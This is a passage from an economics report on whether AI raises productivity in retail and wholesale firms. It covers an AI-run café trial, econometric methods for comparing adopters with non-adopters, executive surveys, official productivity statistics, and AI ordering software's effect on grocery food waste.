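The trials can't show whether an agent makes a shop more productive, because none compared the agent's shop with a similar one run by a human manager. PYMNTS covered the Stockholm café under the headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), while another headline was that the agent was driving the café out of business. The café's early sales and spending can't settle the question, because some customers probably came out of curiosity and much of the spending may have been on setting up.

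Labour is also hard to count. Suppose an agent's shop earns a gross margin of 600 a week and needs 10 hours of shelf-stacking, which gives a margin of 60 per hour of labour. If engineers also spend 20 hours a week correcting the agent and improving its tools, the true figure is 20. A company with hundreds of shops could spread the engineers' time across all of them, but an experiment with one shop can't show how much supervision each would need.

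Replacing a manager with an agent saves little labour compared with the gross margin that a manager's decisions affect. If an agent replaces one manager among the example shop's 40 workers and nothing else changes, gross margin per worker rises by 2.6%. A 2.5% fall in gross margin would cancel this. If the yearly change in margin has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points across shops, a retail chain would need to randomly assign roughly 250 shops to agents and 250 to human managers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

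## Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not

Economists can't randomly assign AI to whole companies the way a retail chain can randomly choose which of its shops get a new system, so they estimate AI's effect on firms in general by comparing companies that chose it with companies that didn't. These comparisons cover everything a company does with AI, including the staff, fees and failed projects that a test of one system can leave out. But adopters differ from other firms in many ways, and AI's effect on a whole firm is usually small compared with normal fluctuations in its business.

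### The standard model

Most studies start from a production function, which relates a firm's output to its inputs. Taking logarithms of the TFP formula in the first section gives

log output = α × log capital + (1 − α) × log labour + productivity.

Logarithms turn percentage differences into sums. The model then splits productivity into parts:

productivity = the firm's usual level + δ × AI use + luck.

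AI use is 1 for a firm that has adopted AI and 0 for one that hasn't. Researchers want to estimate δ, the coefficient on AI use. If δ is 0.03, AI raises output by about 3% with the same inputs.

Suppose two wholesalers have the same number of workers, but only one uses AI. That firm has 10% more capital and produces 5% more than the other. If α is 0.20, the extra capital accounts for 2 percentage points of the difference in output, which leaves 3. Those 3 points measure the effect of AI only if the two firms would have been equally productive without it.

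Output here is usually revenue, so δ also includes any effect of AI on prices.

### Which firms count as AI users

Which firms count as AI users depends on the survey question. In figures that Castellacci cites, 7% of American firms said they used AI to produce goods or services, but 17% said they used it in any business function. A grocer that uses a chatbot only to write job adverts would count under the broad question and probably not under the narrow one. The US Census Bureau switched from the narrow to the broad question in November 2025. The adoption rate it reported was 10% just before the change and 19.8% by late April 2026, so much of the apparent growth may come from the wording.

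The European Central Bank (2026) reports that 38% of euro area firms make significant or moderate use of AI. The bank also surveyed firms about robotic process automation, which often just follows fixed rules.

Both narrow and broad survey questions can make the estimated gain from AI too small. If 17% of firms use AI but a narrow question identifies only 7%, about one in nine of the supposed non-users is a user, and a true gain of 2% is measured as 1.8%. A broad question can lower the estimate more. If half of the firms that answer yes use AI only to draft emails and gain nothing, the average gain among users halves.

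Researchers without survey data look for traces of AI elsewhere.

| Source | A firm counts as a user if | Retailers it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | A manager says so | Those whose manager doesn't know the stock software contains AI |
| Job adverts or job records | It seeks or employs AI specialists | Those that rent their software |
| Patents | It patents AI inventions | Nearly all that buy AI |
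| Annual reports, investor calls | Its executives describe using AI | Unlisted chains, and those that exaggerate or keep quiet |

Alekseeva, Giné and colleagues (2020), in *AI Adoption and Firm Performance*, counted online job adverts that asked for AI skills. Firms that posted more of these adverts were larger and invested more, but were not consistently more productive. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) uses a much looser rule, counting a firm as an adopter in every year if it had at least one AI-related position in any year from 2010 to 2022. Under that rule, adopters make up 61% of the yearly records.

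Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used a language model to score large American companies from 1 (no adoption) to 5 (AI deeply integrated into the business), based on passages about AI in their annual reports. American law forbids companies from misleading investors in these reports, which discourages them from making up claims, but they might leave out uses of AI that don't interest investors. The electronics chain Best Buy scored 2 for 2024 based on a passage about training staff to help customers with AI products, which has little to do with how the chain runs its own business.

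By this measure, many American retailers use AI somewhere in the business, but few use it deeply. In 2025, 53% of the firms classed as "retailing" scored 3, which means AI was part of specific products or processes. About 12% scored 4 or 5, apparently two companies out of 17. None of the supermarket and general merchandise chains scored above 3. Yu and colleagues moved Amazon to the technology sector, so these figures exclude it.

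Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, used transcripts of 340,361 calls between listed companies and investors. They used a language model to classify whether each sentence about AI described real use, and its labels matched those of human readers on 87% of 500 test sentences. They counted a company as an adopter once it had described using AI in two consecutive quarters, which filters out passing mentions.

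These sources contain little information about what the AI does. Only 4 of the 44 firm-level studies that Castellacci reviewed record its purpose, and only one compares the effects of different purposes. A supermarket with excellent ordering software and one with a useless chatbot are both coded as 1, and δ averages over the two.

### Why adopters look more productive

Suppose that AI raises output per worker by 2% in every firm that uses it, and that strong firms are more likely to adopt it.

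| | Firms | Firms that adopt AI | Output per worker without AI | Output per worker with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong firms | 100 | 60 | 90,000 | 91,800 |
| Weak firms | 100 | 20 | 60,000 | 61,200 |

The 80 adopters average 84,150 per worker and the 120 other firms average 70,000. Someone who simply compared these averages would conclude that AI raises productivity by 20%, ten times the true effect.

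*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* reports that firms with AI positions have an average turnover of 3,664 million, compared with 180 million for other firms. Part of that gap arises because a firm needs only one AI specialist to count as an AI user, and a company with 50,000 employees is far more likely than a corner shop to have one.

The factors that lead firms to adopt AI also tend to raise productivity directly. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied 24 industries in 15 EU countries and found more AI use where firms had trained their staff in computing and invested in organisation and management. A well-run chain with skilled staff would probably outperform its rivals even without AI. The bias in comparing adopters with other firms can also go the other way. Yu and colleagues suggest that firms with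 less productive employees may see more reason to adopt AI.

### Four corrections and what they assume

**Firm fixed effects** compare each firm with itself in other years. In the example, a strong firm that adopts AI goes from 90,000 to 91,800, so the estimate is the correct 2%. The method removes every lasting difference between firms, such as a good location, but not changes that happen at the same time as AI adoption. If a new chief executive buys forecasting software and closes the worst branches in the same year, the estimate for the software will include the effect of the closures. The method also can't use firms that have had AI from the start. This matters because the ECB finds that firms founded around or after late 2022 are much more likely to use AI intensively.

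**Control-function methods** deal with what managers know and databases don't. A retailer that expects a strong year hires more staff, and an ordinary regression then credits the staff with sales that strong demand would have brought anyway. To correct this, researchers infer the manager's expectations from another decision, often how much material the firm buys. They assume that of two firms with the same staff and capital, the one that buys more expects to be more productive. They also assume that productivity partly carries over from year to year:

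productivity this year = ρ × productivity last year + δ × AI use last year + surprise.

A firm chose its existing capital before the surprise, so the two should be unrelated, and researchers pick the α that makes their correlation zero. In this version, δ is only the first year's gain from AI. If ρ is 0.7 and δ is 1%, a firm that keeps using AI eventually gains 1% ÷ (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3%.

The assumption about purchases fits retailers poorly because their main purchase is the goods they sell. If a grocer's ordering software prevents waste, the grocer can sell as much while buying less. Researchers using this method could wrongly attribute the smaller purchases to a manager's low expectations.

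**Difference-in-differences** assumes, as in a staged rollout, that adopters and other firms would otherwise have changed equally. Comparing whole companies adds another problem, because they adopt in different years and older versions of the method use early adopters as a comparison for late ones. If early adopters are still gaining 2% a year when a late adopter gains its first 2%, the measured effect of the late adoption is zero. Rice and Guerrini used both an older version and a newer one that avoids this problem. They estimated that adopters' revenue growth slowed by 2.0 percentage points a year with the older version and 1.1 with the newer one.

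**Instrumental variables** use an outside influence that pushes some firms towards AI. The estimate is

effect of AI = difference in productivity ÷ difference in adoption,

where both differences are between firms that got the push and firms that didn't. Suppose 40% of the pushed firms adopt AI and 20% of the others do, and the pushed firms are 0.8% more productive. The estimated effect is 0.8% ÷ 0.20, or 4%. This is right only if the push affects productivity through AI and in no other way. If half of the 0.8% has another cause, the true effect is 2%. Dividing by a small difference in adoption multiplies even a slight flaw in the instrument, here by five.

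### What the studies find

The best-known European estimate comes from *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank. It uses a survey of more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the US. *AI Investment and Firm Productivity* (Kikuchi, 2025) is a smaller study of 547 Japanese firms from 2018 to 2023.

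| Study | Measure of AI use | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues | Survey, "big data analytics and AI" | Instrument: adoption by similar US firms | Labour productivity +4% |
| Kikuchi | Survey of AI investment | Instrument: chief executive's age and background | TFP +2.4% |
| Rice and Guerrini | Investor calls | Difference-in-differences, 1,296 matched pairs | Revenue per employee: no clear change |
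| Yu and colleagues | Annual reports | Firm fixed effects, 510 firms | Revenue per employee: no clear link |

The two studies that use instrumental variables find gains, while the other two find no clear effect. The instruments may correct for bias that remains in the other studies, but the difference could also come from flawed instruments or from errors in using executives' statements to investors to identify which firms use AI.

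Aldasoro and colleagues match each European firm with American firms of the same sector and size that have similar management practices, investment, innovation and access to finance. They use the American firms' AI adoption rate as an instrument for the European firm's own adoption. A European firm can't influence what its American peers do, which rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation. But the matching uses traits that themselves raise productivity. A well-managed European retailer is matched with well-managed American firms, which adopt more AI, so the instrument partly measures the retailer's own management. The study controls for country, sector, year and financial differences, but these controls may not remove all of this bias.

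The survey's American sample is also small, at about 800 firms. If the matching divided them into 16 equal groups, each adoption rate would be estimated from 50 firms, and a true rate of 35% could easily be estimated as 25% or 45%.

Employment didn't change, and Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the 4% gain in labour productivity to capital deepening, meaning more equipment and software per worker. With α at 0.20, a 20% rise in capital per worker would be enough to produce the whole gain, in which case δ in the production function would be zero. Adopters also paid higher wages, which might mean that they employed more skilled people. The gains were largest in medium and large firms. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* reports the 4% as an average across non-financial firms of all kinds, with no separate estimate for retail and wholesale trade.

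Kikuchi's instrument is weaker in principle, although it predicts adoption well. Adopters' chief executives were on average 48 years old, compared with 54 at other firms, and 43% had a technical education, compared with 25%. For the method to work, an executive's age, technical education and experience in technology must affect productivity only through AI. But a young engineer who takes over a wholesaler may also affect productivity by replacing the warehouse system, changing suppliers and dismissing managers.

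Kikuchi's equations include firm and year fixed effects, which makes this worse. An executive's education doesn't change from year to year, and everyone ages at the same rate, so the fixed effects leave useful variation in the instruments mainly when a firm replaces its chief executive. Much else is likely to change at the same time.

In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) used a third pair of instruments to estimate a production function for more than 16,000 American companies. They found that firms gain from the AI investments of the companies they hire AI workers from, with effects two to three times as large as for traditional computing. One instrument uses shocks to a firm's hiring network. The other uses differences between states in how strictly they enforce non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining rivals. Strict enforcement also keeps buyers and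 store managers from moving, so it could affect a retailer's productivity without any AI. If the spillovers are real, then in a simple comparison, benefits that a retailer gets from Amazon's AI spending by hiring its workers may look like benefits of the retailer's own.

The studies that find no gain have other problems. Revenue per employee includes the cost of the goods, so it can fall sharply when an online shop switches from buying and reselling goods to taking a commission on independent sellers' sales, even if its staff handle as many orders as before. Yu and colleagues also say that their results are correlations, not causal effects.

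They do find a link with profits. Outside the technology sector, net profit margins were 2.7 percentage points lower when a firm was piloting AI than when it had none, and 12.6 points higher once AI was deeply integrated into the business. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, in which firms pay for software, data and reorganisation first and benefit later. However, only 19 firms outside technology had reached the last stage, and the early dip is no longer statistically significant when the comparison controls for sector-wide changes in each year.

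Rice and Guerrini found that adopters' revenue per employee grew 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly than that of matched firms before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and 1.6 points faster afterwards. The later figure has a 95% interval of about −0.1 to +3.3, so the true difference might be zero. Nearly half of the 1.6 points reflects slower hiring. Matching made the firms similar in size, past growth and profitability, but it can't account for an unannounced restructuring plan that includes both AI and job cuts.

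Average gains may also be a bad guide to what firms that haven't adopted AI would gain from it, because firms with the most to gain tend to adopt first. Suppose 10% of firms in one group use AI. In a second group, whose work suits AI a little better, 20% use it and productivity is 0.4% higher. The extra adopters have gained 4% on average. If a third group, whose work suits AI better still, has 30% adoption and is another 0.2% more productive, its extra adopters have gained 2% on average.

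Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, builds a set of methods for detecting diminishing returns to AI. The study tests them on 20,000 simulated firms, so its results don't measure the gains of real ones. The control-function method estimated the labour and capital coefficients at 0.58 and 0.34, when the true values were 0.60 and 0.30. The main test for diminishing returns would detect the simulated pattern 93% of the time. With only about 40 industries, a standard difference-in-differences check of whether firms followed the same trend beforehand often found a difference that didn't exist.

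One study in Castellacci's review found that, after adjusting for which firms adopt AI, firms that developed their own were still more productive than firms without AI, but firms that bought it were not. This is discouraging for retailers, which mostly buy their AI.

### How many firms it takes

AI can be well worth having and still be invisible in a comparison of firms. Suppose that software saves a retailer 15% of the cost of picking and packing, and that this work makes up 10% of all its costs. The saving for the whole firm is 15% × 10%, or 1.5%. If the yearly change in productivity has a standard deviation of 20% across firms, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the saving needs

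firms per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)² = 15.7 × (20 ÷ 1.5)² ≈ 2,800.

The number rises quickly as the effect shrinks.

| What the study is looking for | Average difference | Firms per group |
|---|---|---|
| A 4% gain | 4% | 390 |
| The 1.5% saving | 1.5% | 2,800 |
| The same saving, if half of the "users" don't really have the software | 0.75% | 11,200 |
| The 0.7% rise in TFP from holding 7% less stock | 0.7% | 12,800 |
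| The 1.5% saving, with an instrument that raises adoption by 20 percentage points | 0.3% | 69,800 |

These numbers are for a sample in which half the firms use AI. If only 7% of firms use AI, a random sample needs about 21,400 firms in total, instead of 5,600, to detect the 1.5% saving.

Following the same firms for several years reduces noise, but it can also dilute the effect. Rice and Guerrini's margin of error for growth in revenue per employee is about 0.9 percentage points a year. A one-off gain of 1.5% raises year-on-year growth for only four quarters, so it adds less than 0.5 points a year to their 13-quarter average. Their finding of no clear change is therefore compatible with a gain large enough to matter to most retailers.

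A study could measure an outcome that AI affects more directly, such as inventory turnover, which can be calculated from the sales and inventory figures that listed retailers publish. In Alibaba's and JD.com's own tests, turnover time changed proportionally more than sales. But cross-firm studies of AI and inventory turnover are hard to find.

### Studies of retail alone

Very few cross-firm or cross-industry studies focus on retail. *The Impact of AI Adoption on Retail Across Countries and Industries* (Liu, 2025) does, but it measures job losses rather than productivity and uses data on whole industries rather than firms. Its data are 200 yearly observations on ten industries in five countries. Across the full sample, Liu found no link between AI adoption and job losses. Liu then looked for the industries closest to a significant result, tested marketing and retail further, and found that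 retail lost fewer jobs where adoption was higher. Even if AI had no effect in any industry, testing ten unrelated industries at the usual 5% level would produce at least one significant result 40% of the time.

The best model for a study of AI in retail is a study of an older technology, barcode scanners. American grocers began to install them in the 1970s, and about 10% of food stores had them by 1984. In *Raising the Barcode Scanner*, Basker linked individual stores that had installed scanners to Census Bureau records, and estimated that scanners raised labour productivity by about 4.5% in the first few years.

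Basker's main comparison leaves out stores that hadn't installed a scanner by the end of 1984. It compares a store that got its scanner in 1978, for example, with one that waited until 1983, using the later adopter to estimate what would have happened at the first store without a scanner. Both belonged to the minority of grocers that adopted early, so they are more alike than an early adopter and a store that saw no need for a scanner. The restriction also reduces errors in the data. If Basker couldn't match a store with a scanner to the Census records by name and address, a comparison with all other food stores might have counted it as having none. In an appendix, Basker repeats the analysis with all food stores to see how much these two problems matter.

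The design still assumes that grocers didn't time their scanner purchases to coincide with other improvements. But a scanner has an installation date and does much the same job in every shop, and neither is true of AI use.

Basker (2015), in *Change at the Checkout*, also compared grocery prices across cities over time and found that scanners lowered them by at least 1.4% in their first decade. Lower prices make the productivity gain harder to see in the accounts. Suppose the example shop becomes 4.5% more productive and handles the same goods with 38.3 workers instead of 40, but also cuts its prices by 1.4%. Its gross margin falls from 3.00 million to 2.86 million. Margin per worker, the usual measure of productivity, falls from 75,000 to about 74,700 because customers have received the whole benefit.

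The early estimates may also have missed much of the barcode's eventual effect. Basker and Simcoe note in *How barcode changed retailing* that most accounts of the retail revolution of the late 1990s and early 2000s emphasize scanning and automated stock management, but that there was little large-sample evidence of their role. If those accounts are right, much of the benefit came more than twenty years after the first scanners. The benefits of AI may be similarly delayed, though ordering software can already use the records that scanners produce.

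Researchers could copy Basker's design if a supplier of ordering or pricing software shared the date each shop started using it. They could then compare hours worked and the quantity of each product sold between shops that started early and shops that started a year or two later. The supplier would have to share its complete customer list, including shops that later cancelled.

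## What executives and official statistics report for retail and wholesale

Another way to find out how AI has affected whole companies is to ask their executives. Executives know which systems they bought and what happened afterwards, but they have to guess what sales and staffing would have been without AI. Most report no effect so far.

### Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) combined surveys of executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia from November 2025 to January 2026. Among the executives, 89% said AI had made no difference to the volume of sales per employee over the past three years. The researchers calculated an average gain of 0.29% by counting an effect of less than 5% as 2.5% and a larger one as 7.5%. Executives expected a gain about five times as large over the next three years, although 60% still expected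 no effect.

The researchers give results by sector only for the UK.

| Effect of AI, according to executives | All firms, four countries | All UK firms | UK retail and wholesale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales per employee, past three years | +0.3% | +0.3% | +0.1% |
| Employment, past three years | 0.0% | −0.1% | −0.1% |
| Sales per employee, next three years | +1.4% | +1.9% | +1.9% |
| Employment, next three years | −0.7% | −1.4% | −2.0% |

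The method would produce a gain of 0.1% if firms with 4% of the sector's workers reported a small benefit and the rest reported none. Yet 71% of British retailers and wholesalers said they used AI, the same as the UK average. The sector figures are rough because the British sample has fewer than 2,800 firms across 14 sectors.

British retailers and wholesalers expect the largest job cuts of any sector. If sales per employee rise by 1.9% and employment falls by 2.0%, total sales volume barely changes, so the whole expected productivity gain comes from employing fewer people. The example shop would sell the same goods with the equivalent of 39.2 workers instead of 40, and its gross margin per worker would rise from 75,000 to about 76,500. Across all sectors, British executives who expected cuts said about two-thirds of them would come from hiring fewer people. Shops should be able to cut jobs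 this way fairly easily because their staff leave often.

Executives in the American and British surveys have been good at forecasting their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead. But AI's effect is harder to forecast, and executives can't check it in their firms' accounts afterwards. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by about 0.5%, while American executives expected it to cut employment by 1.2%.

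### Two answers from the same finance chiefs

Baslandze and colleagues estimated AI's effect on productivity in two ways from their survey of 734 American finance executives. They asked directly how AI had changed output per worker, and they also calculated an "implied" gain from separate answers about sales and staff:

implied gain = change in sales due to AI − change in employment due to AI.

If AI raised sales by 2% and reduced employment by 1%, the implied productivity gain would be 3%. For 2025, the implied gain averaged 0.6%, but executives' direct estimates of the productivity gain averaged 1.8%. For 2026, executives' forecasts put the implied gain at 1.8% and the direct estimate at 3.0%.

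Baslandze and colleagues think the direct answers are probably higher because AI's benefits, including better quality, take time to show up in sales. In each of four broad sectors, the direct answer for 2025 was close to the implied gain for 2026, which fits a delay of about a year. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives, who may be optimistic about both.

The answer options could also create part of the gap. If AI raises a retailer's sales by 0.7% and reduces its staff by 0.7%, output per worker rises by 1.4%. The finance chief then picks "1 to 5%" for productivity, which the researchers count as 3%. But the changes in sales and staff are each below 1%, so the chief picks "little to no change" for both, and the implied gain is zero. The true gain lies between the two estimates. The researchers still found a gap when they assigned other values to the ranges, but this problem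 would remain if "little to no change" still counted as zero.

Neither estimate is specific to retail. *Internet Appendix to “Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce”* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) groups retail and wholesale with hotels, restaurants, transport and warehousing as "low-skill services", the service industries with a below-average share of university graduates. The group's implied gains for 2025 were positive but smaller than those in finance and high-skill services. The appendix also reports that for every four times retail and wholesale executives described AI as improving a role, they described it as replacing one about three times.

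Averages from such surveys can also overstate the gain for an industry. Implied gains were larger at firms that invested in AI mainly to improve their products or reach customers, and some of those customers probably came from rivals. Suppose one of two equally large shops uses a chatbot to win 3% more sales, all from the other shop. The first reports a 3% gain, while the second reports no effect because the researchers asked only about each firm's own use of AI. The survey average is 1.5%, but the shops' combined sales have not changed. Higher prices would also raise the implied gain, because it is calculated from revenue.

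### Why nearly everyone in Nvidia's survey reports a benefit

The chipmaker Nvidia, which earns more when companies buy more AI, surveys retailers and makers of packaged consumer goods every year. Its *From Warehouse to Wallet* reports that 89% of respondents said AI was helping to increase revenue and 95% said it was helping to reduce costs. Three in ten said revenue had risen by more than 10%. Asked how AI had improved their business, 54% mentioned employee productivity.

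The announcement mentions "hundreds of responses" but doesn't explain how Nvidia found the respondents, what jobs they held or how many people declined to answer. By contrast, the American and British surveys that Yotzov and colleagues used recruited executives by telephone, to confirm who they were, and did not pay them.

People with a successful AI project are probably more willing to answer an AI company's survey. Suppose AI has raised revenue at 100 of 1,000 retailers. If 40 of those 100 respond, and only 5 of the other 900 do, 89% of respondents will report higher revenue, although AI raised revenue at only 10% of the retailers.

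The percentages may also leave out companies that don't use AI. Only 91% of respondents said their companies were using or assessing it, so the 95% who reported savings can't be 95% of all respondents. Nvidia may have asked about savings only at companies already using AI. A retailer that gained 0.1% of revenue from a chatbot also counts the same as one that gained 5%, so the percentages don't measure how large the gains were.

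### How many retailers and wholesalers use AI

Official surveys find much less use of AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that about 14% of American retailers used AI in early May 2026, compared with 19.8% of all businesses. About 17% of retailers expected to use it within six months. Wholesalers were also below the national average, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026). Goldschlag's analysis for the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, found that in November 2025 wholesalers expected their rate of use to rise by 5 to 6 percentage points over the next six months. The standard errors for single sectors are 1 to 3 percentage points, so small changes may only reflect sampling error.

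Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reports that about 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024 (cited in Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement*, 2025). The rate was 7.7% in 2021, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu. These figures combine all sectors.

The 14% for American retailers and the 71% for British retailers and wholesalers are not directly comparable. The Census Bureau includes the smallest employers and counts each firm once, while the British survey covers firms with at least ten employees and gives larger ones more weight. If a chain with 910 workers uses AI and nine shops with ten workers each don't, the chain is 10% of the firms but employs 91% of the workers. Weighting explains only part of the difference, though. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026),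 which analysed the Census survey for the winter of 2025–26, found that 18% of firms across all American sectors used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment.

Estimates of AI use also depend on what surveys ask and who answers. The Census Bureau asks about the past two weeks, while Yotzov and colleagues gave senior executives a list of technologies to choose from. They note that estimates from earlier surveys ranged from 9% to 88%. Census respondents often aren't executives and may not know about all the AI their firm uses, while paid online panels can include people who only pretend to be executives.

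In the Census data, 52% of firms that use AI, across all sectors, use it for sales and marketing, while distribution and sourcing are among the least common uses. Many of the retailers in the 14% may therefore use AI to write adverts rather than to order stock or run a warehouse. Only about 10% of the businesses surveyed responded, but that was still around 117,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also reports that only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI.

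### Productivity growth in 2025

Labour productivity grew by 2.9% in American retail and 4.4% in wholesale in 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026). Output here means sales adjusted for price changes.

| | Output | Hours worked | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale | +3.1% | −1.2% | +4.4% |
| Retail | +2.5% | −0.4% | +2.9% |
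| Grocery stores | +0.4% | +3.5% | −3.1% |
| Clothing stores | +8.1% | −2.8% | +11.2% |
| Shoe stores | +0.5% | −8.6% | +10.1% |
| Online and mail-order retailers | +6.3% | −3.6% | +10.3% |

Retail's productivity growth was slightly below its average of 3.2% a year since 1987, a period mostly before today's AI. The timing doesn't suggest an AI effect either. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2025) put growth for 2024 at 4.6% in retail and 1.8% in wholesale. BLS has since revised those figures, but on the first estimates, growth slowed in retail and sped up in wholesale while AI use was rising across American business.

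AI's likely contribution is also small compared with normal year-to-year changes in productivity. If AI makes its users 2% more productive and they account for 14% of the industry's work, the industry gains 0.28%. If they account for 40% because large chains are more likely to use AI, it gains 0.8%. Wholesale output per worker fell by 2.4% in 2023 and rose by 4.2% in 2025, according to *Output per Worker for Wholesale Trade* (2026), a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database.

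Several other changes can produce growth of this size without any AI:

- **Online sales.** Suppose shops sell 250,000 of goods per worker and online retailers sell 750,000, and that 10% of workers are at online retailers. If that share rises to 11%, average sales per worker rise by 1.7%, even though no retailer has become more productive.
- **Closures.** Suppose a chain has ten equally staffed shops, nine with sales of 250,000 per worker and one with 150,000. Closing the weakest raises the average by 4.2%. In shoe stores, nearly all of the growth in 2025 came from fewer hours rather than more output. Closures could produce that pattern, but so could software that replaces staff.
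- **Price measurement.** If retail prices rose by one percentage point more than the official index shows, true productivity growth was about 1.9% instead of 2.9%. Adjusting for quality is especially hard. Output per hour at wholesalers of commercial equipment, which includes computers, has grown by 9.3% a year since 1987, probably in large part because statisticians count a faster computer as more output.

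BLS cautions that labour productivity reflects many influences, including investment, contract workers and managers' skill, so even a perfect measure of an industry's productivity growth couldn't separate out AI's contribution without some comparison between firms or shops.

### How delayed or unmeasured gains would show up

If AI's benefits are real but delayed, costs should appear first, as in the J-curve. Suppose one of the example shop's 40 workers spends a year correcting stock records so that a new ordering system can use them. Gross margin per worker is still 75,000, but the other 39 workers produced the shop's entire margin, about 76,900 each. The year's work is an investment, but the accounts record it as a wage cost. If the system works, margin should rise in later years, and it should rise first in shops that started earlier.

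Later surveys can test whether the gains are delayed. If Baslandze and colleagues are right, finance chiefs asked at the end of 2026 should report changes in sales and staff that imply a productivity gain of about 1.8% for that year. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their surveys twice a year. If executives looking back in 2029 still report about 0.3% instead of the 1.4% they expected, optimism will be a better explanation than delay.

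Gains that sales figures don't capture would appear in other records. If every grocer in a town used better ordering software, stockout rates would fall and shoppers would make fewer wasted trips, but sales per worker might stay the same because no grocer gained customers from the others. A chatbot that answers faster would shorten waiting times without necessarily increasing sales.

As with barcode scanners, savings that retailers pass on to customers through lower prices may not raise revenue per worker. The implied gain in the finance chiefs' survey would therefore exclude these savings, but the BLS figures should include them because BLS adjusts sales for price changes.

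Some of the productivity gain that executives perceive may be time that staff have saved but not yet put to use, for example when warehouse pickers work faster but nobody changes the rota. A company could check by recording what staff do with the saved time.

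## Waste: unsold food, unsold goods and returns

A grocer that throws away less food spends less on goods, so its gross margin rises. BLS industry figures don't capture this gain, because they measure output as price-adjusted sales without subtracting the cost of the goods.

AI could reduce waste by matching orders more closely to demand, which can prevent a surplus. It could also mark food down while there is still time to sell it, or track the age of each item on the shelf. *Proactive food waste prevention in grocery retail supply chains* (2023), which draws on interviews with retail experts, points out that discounts and donations deal with a surplus only after it has arisen. In online shops, better product information could prevent purchases that customers would return.

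### Counting waste

Suppose a grocer handles 1,000 kg of food a week and fails to sell 40 kg. It gives 10 kg to a food bank, sends 10 kg to farms as animal feed and puts 20 kg in landfill. Its unsold food rate, the share of all food handled that goes unsold, is 4%. If it gives the food bank another 10 kg that would have gone to landfill, its landfill waste halves but its unsold food rate stays at 4%.

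*Empirical Market Design in Surplus Food Marketplaces* (Dong, Siddiq and Zhang, 2025) studies a platform through which 465 American food retailers sell their surplus at a discount. The paper measures "food waste diverted" by the volume of sales, which may include food that the retailers could have sold anyway.

Waste can also fall further in value than in weight if the savings are mostly in expensive foods, such as steak, rather than cheap ones, such as potatoes. Many retailers report "shrink", the value of stock they lose before they can sell it, which includes theft and damage as well as spoilage.

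The weight of unsold food in grocery shops on the American West Coast fell by 25% between 2019 and 2022, according to Food Tank. The Pacific Coast Food Waste Commitment's *Big Progress in Reducing Retail Food Waste* (2024) reports that the unsold food rate fell from 3.8% in 2021 to 3.2% in 2022. U.S. Food Waste Pact's *West Coast Retailers Reduce Unsold Food Rates by 30% in Five Years* reports a 30% fall in the rate over a longer period. AI may have contributed, but the Pacific Coast Collaborative, the group of governments behind the Commitment, notes that the pandemic, supply disruptions and high inflation changed how shops operated in the same years.

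National totals are harder to compare. The Pacific Coast Food Waste Commitment's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Reduce Food Waste in Grocery Retail* (2022) gives 10.5 million tons of surplus food for American retail in 2019. Texas McCombs' *Digital Labels Can Help Grocers Waste Less Food* gives 5 million for 2022, and The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle* gives 3.98 million for 2024. Unsold food at the West Coast shops fell by only a quarter while the national figure halved, so much of the national drop probably comes from changes in how the totals are estimated.

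### A better forecast and a fuller shelf

In the earlier fresh-product example, where each unit costs 6, sells for 10 and doesn't keep overnight, the most profitable order met all demand on 40% of days. The last column shows the result if the shopkeeper uses the better forecast and aims to meet all demand on 70% of days instead.

| | Old forecast, 40% target | Better forecast, 40% target | Better forecast, 70% target |
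|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 92.4 | 93.9 | 112.6 |
| Expected sales | 83.8 | 87.1 | 95.4 |
| Expected leftovers | 8.6 | 6.8 | 17.2 |
| Leftovers as share of order | 9.3% | 7.3% | 15.2% |
| Expected profit | 284 | 307 | 279 |

With the better forecast, the shop throws away more than it did with the old one if its target is above about 46%, and twice as much at 70%.

At these prices, keeping the shelf fuller reduces profit below its original level. A 70% target makes sense only if each missed sale costs the shop 14 rather than 4, perhaps because some customers who find the shelf empty do the rest of their shopping elsewhere. Grocers may well think this way, since the Pacific Coast Food Waste Commitment says that shops over-order fresh produce to keep shelves from looking empty.

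A retailer can therefore use the same forecast to reduce waste, to reduce stockouts or to do some of both, so a trial needs to report the effect on each.

### AI ordering in American grocery shops

A Pacific Coast Food Waste Commitment case study describes pilots at two unnamed national chains between 2020 and 2022. One chain used ordering software from Afresh and the other from Shelf Engine, in more than 1,300 shops altogether. The software covered fruit and vegetables, plus deli products at one chain. Food waste fell by an average of 14.8% per shop. The case study also reports labour efficiency gains of up to 20% per shop, because staff spent less time ordering, restocking and dealing with spoiled stock.

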